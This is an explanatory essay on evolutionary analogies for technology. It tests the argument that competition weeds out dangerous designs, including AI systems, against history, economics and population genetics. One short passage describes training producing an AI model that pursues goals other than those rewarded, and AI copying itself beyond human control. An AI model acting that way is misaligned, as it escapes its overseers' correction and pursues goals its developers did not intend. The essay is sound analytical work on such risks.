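# Evolutionary analogies for technology and AI: does selection remove dangerous designs?

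## What it means to say that technology evolves

Evolutionary analogies for technology compare how tools, machines and software change with how species change. Inventors produce many versions of a thing, users keep some and drop others, and manufacturers copy the ones that users keep. Historians, economists and psychologists have used the comparison to explain how technology develops. Others argue from it that bad designs die out much as badly adapted animals do, so trial, error and competition will remove dangerous designs, including dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems, without anyone planning it. This "filter argument" needs six premises, about such matters as who notices a harm and how soon, and biology alone cannot settle them. Biologists also use "evolve" in a fairly exact sense, and some of the argument's appeal probably comes from using the word more loosely.

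### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. A population evolves as long as its individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. He later turned such conditions into matters of degree, in what he calls Darwinian spaces. Lewontin restated the conditions in 1985, and the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that this version works best as an if-then claim: if a trait meets the three conditions, we should expect it to evolve.

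Lewontin did not include genes in his list. He noted that offspring could just as well resemble their parents through culture, and that any entities in nature that vary, reproduce and inherit may evolve. He did not require scarcity either. If one strain of bacteria divides faster than another, the two are under selection even when they have more broth than they can use.

Hammers can meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary in the weight and shape of their heads and in the length and material of their handles. Carpenters buy some patterns more than others, so makers produce more of those and rival makers imitate them. Makers reuse last year's drawings and moulds, so each new batch resembles its predecessor more than it resembles a competitor's hammers. A person has to do the copying, but Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open. Each pattern of hammer is a variant, meaning one version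 of an organism, design or AI model that differs from others in its population.

Fitness is the condition that causes trouble. In biology, it means how many copies a variant leaves compared with its rivals. For a product, it means how widely people adopt and imitate it, which may not match how good it is. Suppose that in each round of production every hammer of a new design leaves *w*₁ successors and every hammer of the old design leaves *w*₂. The ratio of new to old then multiplies by *w*₁/*w*₂ per round. If the new design starts as one hammer in a hundred and has a 10 per cent advantage, it makes up half of all hammers after about 48 rounds. This result is the same whatever gives the new design its advantage. It may drive nails better, or it may be cheap and have a handle that splits after two winters, so the carpenter buys another. In the second case, the splitting handle increases the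 hammer's fitness.

In biology, too, a variant can spread without being better. Lewontin describes a mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora* in which abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy from food) take over from the normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. Fitness also depends on the surroundings. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in which an ordinary strain and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary strain took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant 2.0. At those rates, the ordinary strain would grow about thirtyfold in twenty minutes and the mutant about a thousandfold.

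### From Butler to the economists

The comparison is nearly as old as Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist. Butler wanted someone to classify machines into genera and species and trace their descent, such as that of the pocket watch from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In place of natural selection, he put "subservience to the use of man", meaning that people keep and improve the machines that serve them. He also recognized that machines depend on people to reproduce.

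Butler reached the opposite conclusion from the filter argument. He reasoned that because each improvement serves somebody, people will keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, until humans are to machines what horses and dogs are now to humans. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter is at least half a joke (it imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and Butler offers no evidence that things will go this way. Still, his reasoning is a problem for anyone who trusts selection for usefulness, because a long series of steps, each of which suited its user, can end somewhere that none of the users would have chosen.

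A century later the Polish writer Stanisław Lem compared biological and technological evolution in a chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964). The first motor car looked like a coach and the first aeroplane like a kite, much as the first amphibians looked like fish. The giant airships of the 1930s reminded him of the outsized last members of a dying lineage, and he likened chrome trim on cars to the peacock's tail, with buyers' fashions in place of mates' preferences. Lem did not admire evolution as a designer. According to the University of Minnesota Press (2013), he thought evolution had no plan and moved in jumps full of mistakes, false starts and blind alleys. He also insisted that the two processes differ, chiefly in that people drive technical change and can judge it morally, which they cannot do with biological evolution. He never quite settled how the two relate, and *Indecision and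 Splendid Excess* (2013), an article on these analogies, counts his indecision among the book's strengths.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed blind variation and selective retention as a general formula. The Principia Cybernetica Web explains that "blind" means the processes that generate new candidates have, at the lowest level, no foresight about which will work. Campbell claimed that some such process lies behind every genuine increase in knowledge. Gary Cziko, who defends this claim in *Universal Selection Theory*, concedes that some wordings make it nearly true by definition, but he thinks it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. Campbell extended the idea to whole societies in a 1965 essay that *Evolution*, a later homage to him, ranks among the earliest and most influential applications of Darwinian theory to culture.

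When applying Campbell's formula to technology, it helps to consider variation and selection separately. An engineer who understands metal fatigue produces variants less blindly than mutation does. Whether selection is blind depends instead on whether anyone with foresight decides which variants people go on to copy.

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the meme, a unit of culture, such as an idea, a habit or a design, that replicates and competes with other memes as genes do. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), compared firms to organisms. Firms follow routines, and the routines of profitable firms spread as those firms grow and others imitate them. The historian George Basalla, in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), compared types of made object to species, and individual hammers or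 steam engines to members of a species. People choose among these objects under economic, military, social and cultural pressures. Basalla thought this was closer to breeding plants and animals than to natural selection, because people choose with goals in mind.

In *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2008) grades such theories by how closely they resemble biological evolution. A theory is weakly analogous to biology if it has counterparts for at least two of the three conditions. To be strongly analogous, it needs counterparts for all three and at least one further feature: genetic reproduction, mutation and recombination, or blindness. Basalla's theory has the three conditions but none of the further features, so Brey classes it as weakly analogous.

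The economic historian Joel Mokyr objected to treating objects as the unit of evolution. Washing one's hands or steering by the stars may involve no special object, and what people pass on is a technique, a set of instructions. Techniques depend on a stock of knowledge, roughly as bodies depend on genes. Brey gives the example of the humoral theory of disease, which led physicians to bleed and purge patients with fever. They did so for many centuries, which is evidence against the claim that only techniques that work survive.

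Mokyr explains such delays by arguing that people select ideas quickly only when the evidence is "tight", which it was not in medicine. Mokyr (2017), in *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought*, recalls that Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that germs cause infection, but that the evidence became strong enough to transform medicine only in the last third of the nineteenth century. In the same essay, Mokyr is less enthusiastic about the whole framework than he had been in the 1990s, and says that the analogy "could mislead as much as it could enlighten". He keeps the parts about surplus and selection (societies produce more ideas than they can absorb) but stresses that people choose ideas consciously, which nothing in nature does.

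### Where selection acts on AI systems

People who say that AI systems evolve may mean any of four processes, and the differences matter because each process has a different selector.

One is training, which adjusts an AI model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make it up. A computer measures how far the model's output is from a target, uses calculus to work out which small change to each parameter would reduce the gap, makes those changes and repeats the process. Researchers often say that this "selects for" whatever behaviour scores well. By Lewontin's conditions they are using the term loosely, because there is usually one network rather than a population, the network leaves no offspring, and the changes are calculated to improve the score, whereas mutations are accidental. Training does resemble biological selection in putting no direct pressure on a trait that never affects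 the score.

Developers also choose among candidate models. A company may train several versions, or save snapshots during training, then test them, release one and abandon the rest. It then reuses data, code and sometimes parameters from the released model in the next generation. All three conditions hold here, and the closest biological analogy is dog breeding. Selection in which humans control which variants reproduce is usually called domestication. It does not imply that the result is safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

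Once a model is on sale, buyers and users do the selecting. A widely adopted system brings in money to develop its successors, and competitors imitate it. Each buyer chooses deliberately, but no buyer decides how the whole population of products changes, and buyers can respond only to what they can see. The filter argument is mostly about this process.

Finally, software can spread without anyone choosing it, as computer worms have done for decades. AI systems that copied themselves without human control and competed for resources would be feral AI, and selection among them would be blind. Butler thought machines could not reach this stage until they had something like reproductive organs, but the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition among companies and armed forces exposes AI to natural selection well before that.

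People often wrongly use evidence about one of these processes as evidence about another. A company that tests a model, finds it dangerous and shelves it is acting like a breeder who culls an animal. Its decision doesn't show whether customers would have rejected the same model.

A different argument compares the training of AI models with natural selection. Natural selection shaped human beings by reproductive success, yet most people do not try to leave as many descendants as they can, and many use contraception. Training that rewards a model for one thing might similarly produce a model that pursues another. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes this comparison. Critics reply that evolution acted on a genome, which only sets up a brain that then does its own learning, while training adjusts the model's parameters directly. The filter argument is separate from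 this dispute because it concerns which models spread once they exist, not which goals training produces. A model could have exactly the goals its developer intended and still be both dangerous and popular.

### When the comparison supports a conclusion

Campbell (1975), in *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, describes two ways to predict the future from evolutionary theory. One is to extrapolate the long record of improving adaptation. The other is to ask what produced that adaptation and whether the same process is operating now. Campbell took the second approach, and it made him doubtful about modern technology. He wrote that natural selection is slow and needs steady pressure in one direction over long periods, large numbers of competing units, and innovations that leave their surroundings almost unchanged, so that the same standard applies to successive variants.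 He thought this kind of selection more likely to work on neighbourhood laundries than on nations, of which there are too few, and he worried that technical change might be altering its own environment too fast for any consistent pressure to act. He raised these points as possibilities, without measurements. His conclusion, which does not depend on them, was that evolutionary theory justifies "no automatic optimism", and no automatic pessimism either, until somebody specifies the selection at work.

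An analogy between evolution and technology supports a conclusion about technology only if the mechanism behind that conclusion is present in both. Natural selection removes a harmful mutation when the harm leaves its carriers with fewer offspring. A hammer whose head flies off can disappear in a similar way, because the people it injures stop buying it and warn their friends. But if a hammer works very well and the forge that makes it poisons a stream ten miles away, the carpenters who use it lose nothing and the design sells as well as before. The fact that natural selection removes harmful mutations then gives no reason to expect the design to disappear.

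## The argument that bad designs eliminate themselves

People who trust selection to make technology safe often have in mind designs that fail and so stop being made, such as a hammer whose head flies off. The French philosopher Émile Chartier, who wrote as Alain, gave a classic example in 1908. He said that builders copy every boat from another boat, and that a very badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Reasoning "in the manner of Darwin", he concluded that the sea itself fashions the boats, keeping those that function and destroying the others. The English wording in *Émile Chartier*, an online collection of his sayings, comes from a 2008 paper on Polynesian canoes by Rogers and Ehrlich.

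Alain was writing a newspaper column, which ran daily in the *Dépêche de Rouen* from February 1906 to September 1914, according to the foreword to *Les Propos d'Alain* (1920). His remark is about boats, and he doesn't extend it to dangerous products in general. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* makes a similar point more cautiously, saying that Polynesian explorers with better boats or better navigation plausibly survived their voyages more often and lived to pass on what they knew.

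### Six premises

To get from Alain's boats to the filter argument, one has to assume that six things are true of technology in general:

1. Copying: new designs copy those that worked.
2. Visibility: people notice the harm and trace it to the design.
3. Cost: the harm loses the design copies.
4. Speed: the design loses those copies before the harm has spread far.
5. Survival: no single failure ends the learning.
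6. Separability: makers can drop the harmful trait without losing the useful one.

The conclusion is that dangerous designs disappear before they cause large-scale harm, without anyone having to identify them in advance. If any premise is false, a dangerous design may still disappear, but selection no longer gives us a reason to expect it. We can see this by changing one thing at a time in Alain's harbour.

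The argument works only if builders copy the boats that come back. If they drew each new boat from scratch, the sea would still sink the bad ones, but next year's boats would be no better on average, because nothing would carry over from one year to the next.

Now suppose that builders do copy, but the paint on the hulls slowly poisons the crews. The men fall ill ten years later, and their families blame the damp. The boats still come home, so builders go on copying them and their paint. In Alain's example, the harm hardly needs to be visible, because a leaky boat sinks and builders can copy the boats that return without knowing why the others sank. Many products survive the harm they cause, so somebody has to connect the harm to the product.

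Even a visible harm will not eliminate a design unless it falls on the people who choose the design. A new boat, like the forge that poisons a distant stream, might harm only other people. If it caught so many fish that the next village went hungry, its owners would lose nothing and order more. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who neither made nor chose the product.

Whether selection removes a bad design soon enough to prevent much harm depends on how long the fault takes to show compared with how fast the design spreads. Suppose the number of boats with a new kind of keel doubles every year. If the keel starts to break after two years, there are by then four such boats for every one at the start. If it starts to break after ten years, there are about a thousand. If builders then abandon the keel, selection will have removed the design, but only after many crews have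 drowned.

The argument depends on people surviving a bad design so that they can build a better one. That premise fails if the whole village is aboard one ship when it sinks.

A little arithmetic shows why separability matters. Suppose an ordinary fishing boat leaves one successor on average, and a tall sail gets the catch to market sooner but makes a boat more likely to capsize. The sail adds *b* successors because owners earn more, and subtracts *c* because some boats capsize. A boat with a tall sail then leaves 1 + *b* − *c* successors, so the design spreads whenever *b* is greater than *c*, however many people drown. If a builder finds a way to get the speed without the danger, the safer boat leaves 1 + *b* successors and replaces the dangerous one. If nobody can, competition still favours the dangerous boat over the slow one as long as *b* is greater than *c*.

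### Strong and weak versions

In the strong version of the filter argument, selection alone is enough to remove dangerous designs. In the weak version, selection works together with investigation, liability and regulation, which help make the argument's premises true. Investigators trace harms that users would miss. Courts can make manufacturers pay for harm to strangers by awarding damages. Regulators who require tests before sale give faults time to appear while there are still few copies.

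The weak version is much easier to believe, but less follows from it. It doesn't require anyone to pick out the dangerous designs in advance, but it relies on institutions that somebody has to set up and pay for, so it can't show that we could do without those institutions. The two versions are easy to confuse. For example, someone might cite the safety of airliners as evidence that competition needs no help, when that safety owes a great deal to crash investigators. Alain's boats do illustrate the strong version, since his harbour has no inspector.

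### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of his ideas from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, calls the approach "evolutionary". Wildavsky contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually through central control over what people may try. Resilience means letting people try things and building the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong.

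His main argument for resilience is that planners often can't know enough for anticipation to work. According to *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, they would have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less prediction, but it does require general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organization, that people can use on problems nobody foresaw. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in *Reason* magazine, describes many people trying unfamiliar things on a small scale. Some of them come to harm, but everyone else learns where the hazards are before society has committed itself to a response.

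Preventing trials also leaves more errors uncorrected, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) points out that first models are rarely reliable and that a second generation cannot learn from a first that was never built. He thought that a rule against any trial without a guarantee of safety would have stopped the steam engine.

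Wildavsky expected nuclear energy to lose to its competitors if it proved more costly, or more dangerous at a comparable cost. The first part is straightforward, but the second holds only if the danger costs somebody money, such as through repairs, insurance or damages, because households buying electricity don't usually ask how likely the reactor is to melt down. So his prediction assumes the cost premise, which the letter doesn't argue for.

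Wildavsky is much more careful about survival. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a long review by a sociologist, quotes Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses". Wildavsky also proposes a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks and sometimes failing. Competition and backup systems protect the whole by dividing the risk, but only if the parts fail independently. Short stresses this condition because in large, tightly connected systems one failure can cause another.

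Wildavsky had seen the problem ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) consider a society that seems so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They write that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Wildavsky made similar concessions in his 1979 letter, arguing that leaving everything to resilience would overload our ability to respond, so we should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occur. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry.

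He therefore defends a weak version of the argument, which allows some regulation but much less than most governments preferred. He favours anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He also gives the courts a role, and admires the older law of personal injury because it let judges fit the remedy to the harm after it happened. Under that law, victims generally had to show that somebody was at fault. He thinks that strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, turned the courts into something like regulators. Martin Katzman, in his 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, finds this criticism surprising, since compensation spreads the losses from accidents and is itself a means of resilience. Short objects instead that injury law has not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to appear. If he is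 right, liability works least well against these delayed injuries, which are also the hardest to notice.

Another of Wildavsky's principles counts against the filter argument. He held that safety and harm are "intertwined in the same acts and objects", and argued against regulators that banning a product for its dangers may also remove its safety benefits. The principle applies equally to competition, because buyers can't reject a product's harm and keep its benefit when both come in the same object. Wildavsky could accept this because he judged technologies by their net benefit and did not require an absence of harm. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants selection to remove dangerous designs, since a design can have a large net benefit and still be very dangerous.

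### Firms that behave as if they were rational

Economists have used selection to explain why firms seem to make sensible decisions. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that firms can't strictly maximize their profits when they don't know which choice will turn out best. Competition still removes firms that don't make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will still have travellers on it, without assuming that any of them chose wisely. Alchian added that firms imitate successful rivals, which plays the role of copying in the evolutionary analogy.

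Milton Friedman used the same reasoning in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the common assumption that firms maximize their returns. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they did, just as the leaves on a tree lie as if each had calculated how to get the most sunlight. A firm that happens to maximize its returns, even out of habit, prospers and expands, while one that doesn't will lose resources.

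Neither argument depends on an investigator or a regulator, so both resemble the strong version. But they concern profit, and Alchian and Friedman were not trying to show that markets make products safe. Their arguments support that conclusion only if we add that harm reduces profit, which is the cost premise again.

### The argument applied to AI

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos applies the argument to AI. He says that a learned system (one that acquires its behaviour from data) which didn't do what we want "would be severely unfit and soon die out", while systems even slightly better at serving us would multiply with each generation. The passage mentions no courts or inspectors, so by itself it is a strong version of the argument. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, who quote it in *The Selfish Machine?*, read it as a description of domestication,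 and they expect harmful systems to be at a disadvantage only if other things are equal.

"Soon" is plausible for severely unfit systems, but less so for a system whose faults only slightly reduce how often it is copied. If such a system makes up half the population and leaves 1 per cent fewer copies per round than its rivals, it would take about 460 rounds to fall to 1 per cent of the population, by the same arithmetic as for the hammers. It also matters who "we" are. A program that writes convincing letters for a swindler does exactly what its user wants, and the people who receive the letters have no say in whether he keeps using it.

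The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker give engineers a larger role. LeCun has often compared AI with the jet engine, which engineers made reliable by building, testing and refining it over many years, without first working out a complete theory of how to make it safe. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people develop AI, like other technologies, step by step, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety as well as performance. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the pseudonymous blogger Gyges observes that new AI systems generally resemble their predecessors, and finds it hard to see how a series of small steps could suddenly go very wrong. Gyges allows for an exception if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand the systems they already have.

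This is a weak version, since engineers investigate failures and correct them on purpose. That has advantages over leaving the matter to customers, because an engineer can discard a prototype before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, and can look for the part that failed and change only that. But it still works only if the test reveals the fault, the company has a reason to fix it, and the failure leaves people able to try again. People can easily try again after an engine blows up on a test stand. LeCun and Pinker expect the same to be true of AI failures, and much of their disagreement with people who fear an AI catastrophe is about that expectation.

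Boudry and Friederich cite a 2019 article by Anthony Zador and LeCun for another of LeCun's optimistic arguments, that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive to dominate because natural selection didn't produce them. The filter argument relies on AI evolving, so an optimist can consistently accept both only by distinguishing blind selection, which may favour a drive to dominate, from selection by people who can recognize such a drive and don't want it.

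### From "it survived" to "it is good"

A design's survival does not prove its quality, though Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* comes close to arguing that it does. Wildavsky notes that society keeps getting safer although people keep introducing new hazards, and concludes that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Some of the gains have been large. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that the American death rate from typhoid fever fell from 26.7 per 100,000 people in 1900–04 to 0.1 in 1950.

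Short thinks the inference goes too far. He replies that many "new" hazards are ones scientists have only recently discovered, and that people are healthier partly because of extensive public health monitoring, which governments might never have done if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. Typhoid seems to fit Short's account better than Wildavsky's, since cities reduced it largely by filtering and chlorinating the water for all their residents at once. We can't tell from an overall improvement in safety how much of it came from competition and how much from measures like these, let alone whether each surviving product contributed.

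Survivors may also just have been lucky, as Alchian recognized. If 64 firms each stake their business on a coin toss once a year, we should expect one to be left after six years, and its owner may well mistake that luck for good strategy. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that in small populations even harmful variants can become more common by chance.

The filter argument can avoid this mistake because it uses a design's harm to predict what will happen to its number of copies. We can measure harm without looking at sales, for example by counting injuries, and then check whether the designs that injure more people become less common relative to the others. If they don't, the argument is wrong about those designs. If they do, we have learned only that one kind of bad design becomes rare, not that the remaining designs are good.

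Survival can still be some evidence of safety, but only against harms for which the premises hold. If carpenters have used the same pattern of hammer for fifty years, its head probably doesn't fly off, because they would have noticed and bought another. Their continued use of it is not evidence that the forge making the hammers doesn't pollute the stream below.

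## How selection treats harmful mutations in living populations

The filter argument gets much of its appeal from a real process, purifying selection, in which a mutation becomes rarer if it leaves its carriers with fewer offspring. As with Alain's boats, nobody has to notice the harm or trace its cause. Purifying selection is effective at removing mutations that harm their carriers early in life, but some other harmful mutations persist indefinitely and a few spread. Geneticists call a mutation "deleterious" when it harms its carrier. The filter argument is about harm to anybody, so this report uses a wider term, "toxic mutation", for a new variant that does serious harm to its carrier, to others or to the whole population.

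### Thinning without clearing

Suppose a carrier of a harmful variant leaves 1 − *s* offspring for every one that a normal individual leaves. As with the hammers, the ratio of harmful to normal copies is then multiplied by the same factor, 1 − *s*, each generation. If *s* is 0.1, the ratio halves in about seven generations and falls to a hundredth of its starting value in 44, or more than a thousand years for humans. Halving takes roughly 0.7/*s* generations, so a variant one-tenth as harmful lasts about ten times as long.

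Meanwhile, new mutations keep producing the variant. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, derives where mutation and selection balance. Let *q* be the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and μ the chance that a normal copy mutates into it in one generation. Each generation, mutation adds about μ(1 − *q*) to the variant's share, and selection removes about *sq*(1 − *q*). These amounts are equal when *q* = μ/*s*. With μ = 0.00001 and *s* = 0.1, the variant settles at 0.0001, or one copy in 10,000.

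That result assumes that the mutation harms every carrier. Many harmful variants are recessive, so they harm only individuals who inherit a copy from each parent. A given copy is paired with a second one with probability *q*, so its average disadvantage is *sq*, and mutation and selection balance at *q* = √(μ/*s*). With the same numbers, that is 0.01, a hundred times higher. One person in 10,000 then has the disease, while nearly 2 per cent of people carry a single copy and are healthy. Selection has no effect on the copies in these healthy carriers, so something like the visibility premise does hold here.

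Frank also compares the rates of selection and mutation as a harmful variant becomes rarer. When every carrier suffers and one copy of the gene in a hundred is harmful, selection removes harmful copies 100 times as fast as mutation adds them. At one in 10,000 the rates are equal, and below that mutation is faster. So selection makes a harmful variant rare but doesn't eliminate it. Even a mutation that kills every carrier before it can breed (*s* = 1) still appears in each generation as new copies arise. In 1935, J. B. S. Haldane used this reasoning to estimate from the number of men with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, that about one copy of the gene in 50,000 mutates each generation.

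How common a harmful variant remains therefore depends on how often it arises as well as how strongly selection acts against it. If the mutation occurs twice as often, a variant that harms every carrier settles at twice the frequency. In a population of a million bacteria, a frequency of one in 10,000 still means about 100 carriers. The population can tolerate them if each harms only itself, but not if a single carrier could destroy the whole population.

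Luck also affects how many offspring an individual leaves. In a population of *N* breeding individuals, each with two copies of every gene, luck outweighs selection when a mutation's disadvantage *s* is below about 1/(2*N*). This threshold is 0.00005 for a population of 10,000 and 0.01 for a population of 50. By a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, one new copy of a variant with a disadvantage of 0.001 has about a 1 in 110 chance of taking over the population of 50, compared with 1 in 100 for a harmless variant, so selection makes hardly any difference. In the population of 10,000, the harmful variant has practically no chance. Small populations can therefore accumulate slightly harmful mutations, shrink because of them, and then accumulate more. Campbell's doubt about selection among nations rests on a related point.

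### What the Price equation requires

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that describes selection in general. It applies to any population whose members leave different numbers of copies, and to any trait that one can measure. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

Change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

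Here *z* is the trait and *w* is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is neither tendency. The transmission term, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, Δ*z*, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring.

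Let *z* be the harm a variant does, to anyone. Suppose half the population does 10 units of harm and half does none, so average harm is 5. If the harmful half has a relative fitness of 0.9 and the harmless half 1.1, the covariance between fitness and harm is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and average harm falls to 4.5 in the next generation. If both halves are equally fit, the covariance is zero and average harm stays at 5. If the harmful half has the higher fitness, 1.1 against 0.9, average harm rises to 5.5. So selection lowers average harm only if harm and fitness are negatively correlated. The filter argument's cost premise is that the same negative correlation holds for technology.

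Even when more harmful variants tend to leave fewer offspring, average harmfulness may not fall, because offspring may be more harmful than their parents. In mutation–selection balance, the reduction from selection (the negative covariance term) cancels the increase from new mutations (the positive transmission term).

The word "beneficial" can mislead here. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) follows ordinary biological usage in calling a trait beneficial when its covariance with fitness is positive. By this definition, a trait that ruined every other species on Earth would be beneficial if its carriers left more offspring than their rivals.

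Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line relating fitness to the trait. Selection can therefore change a trait only if the trait varies within the population. If every member is equally harmful, the variance is zero and selection can't reduce the harm, however severe it is.

The equation is an identity, so it can't by itself predict what will happen. Some critics have compared it to telling footballers that they will win if they score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. The equation is similarly useful for the filter argument because it specifies the quantity to measure, which is the covariance between harm and number of copies.

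### Harm that comes after reproduction

In a lecture published in 1952, the biologist Peter Medawar explained why selection is weak against harm that comes late in life. He imagined a stock of test tubes that break at random but never wear out. Old tubes are scarcer than new ones because they have had longer to break. Older animals would likewise be scarcer than young ones even if their bodies never deteriorated, because accidents and predators would kill some every year.

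Suppose a tenth of adults die by accident each year and the survivors breed at a steady rate. About 12 per cent of them are still alive after 20 years of adulthood, so a mutation that kills its carriers at that point reduces their expected offspring by about 12 per cent. A mutation that kills after 40 years reduces them by only 1.5 per cent. Both mutations are fatal, but by the formula μ/*s* the later-acting one settles at about eight times the frequency of the other. If the harm comes after an animal has finished breeding and no longer helps its young, *s* is zero.

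Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder that a single copy of a faulty gene can cause. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, by which time many carriers have had children, each with a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Selection against it is therefore much weaker than it would be against a similar disease that killed in childhood. The disease is still rare, affecting roughly one person in 10,000 in populations of European descent. Weak selection allows a harmful variant to persist, but the variant becomes common only if something else increases its frequency, such as chance or an advantage to its carriers.

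In 1957 the evolutionary biologist George Williams suggested that some genes may help the young and harm the old. Selection would favour these genes because more individuals live long enough to get the benefit than to suffer the harm. He gave the hypothetical case of a gene that helps to harden growing bones but later hardens the arteries.

### Harm that comes with a benefit

Williams's suggestion is a case of antagonistic pleiotropy, in which one gene has both a helpful and a harmful effect. The sickle-cell variant is a well-documented example, although its effects depend on how many copies a person has, not on age. One copy gives considerable protection against severe malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease, which usually kills in childhood if untreated.

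Suppose that malaria reduces the number of offspring of people without the variant by a tenth, and that people with two copies leave no offspring at all. The variant then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent of all copies of the gene, and about one child in 120 has the disease. Without malaria, mutation alone (at the rate of 0.00001 used above) would produce the disease in about one child in 100,000. Selection in a malarial region therefore keeps a fatal disease about 800 times as common, even though the average person has only about 1 per cent more offspring than in a population without the variant. Selection can likewise maintain an AI ability that is both useful and dangerous.

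A harmful variant can also spread because it lies near a helpful one. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so when a useful mutation spreads, nearby variants on the chromosome spread with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. In sexual species, recombination (the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes) eventually separates them, but this may take a long time. If the pair has a net advantage of 10 per cent, it needs about 97 generations to go from one chromosome in 10,000 to half the population. If recombination separates the two variants once in 1,000 generations, only about 9 per cent of the lines of descent would have lost the harmful variant by then.

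A variant on human chromosome 5 increases the absorption of ergothioneine, an antioxidant found in some foods, and seems to have spread among Europeans since the beginning of farming. People who carry it have a higher risk of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. In 2012, Chad Huff and colleagues proposed that this risk comes from one or more neighbouring variants that spread along with it. The statistical association with the disease is better established than this explanation.

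In both hitchhiking and pleiotropy, harm spreads along with a benefit. In hitchhiking, recombination can eventually produce a chromosome with the useful variant but without its harmful neighbour, and selection will then favour that chromosome. In pleiotropy, the same genetic change causes both effects, so recombination can't separate them. Selection can't keep the benefit with less harm until a new mutation makes that possible. The sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, and no less harmful mutation has replaced it everywhere.

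### Genes that bias their own inheritance

A gene can also spread without helping its carrier, if more than the usual half of the carrier's offspring inherit it. In most mammals and many insects, a male has one X and one Y chromosome, and about half his sperm carry each. Sperm with an X produce daughters and sperm with a Y produce sons. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) considered a mutant Y whose sperm always reach the egg before sperm with an X. A male with this "driving" Y has as many children as any other male, but they are all sons and all carry the mutant.

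Hamilton started with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, including one mutant male, and assumed random mating and two offspring per female. A normal male has on average one son, who inherits a normal Y, while a mutant male has two sons, who both inherit the driving Y, so the ratio of driving to normal Y chromosomes doubles every generation. After seven generations there are about 880 females, and few people would notice anything wrong. After ten, half the males carry the driving Y and about 410 females are left. Three generations later there are 13. By the 15th generation, the expected number of females is less than one, and the population dies out.

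The covariance between harm and fitness is positive here. A Y chromosome's fitness is the number of sons that carry it, and the males that do the most damage to the population's future have the most sons. The mutant never becomes less fit than the normal Y, even in the last generation.

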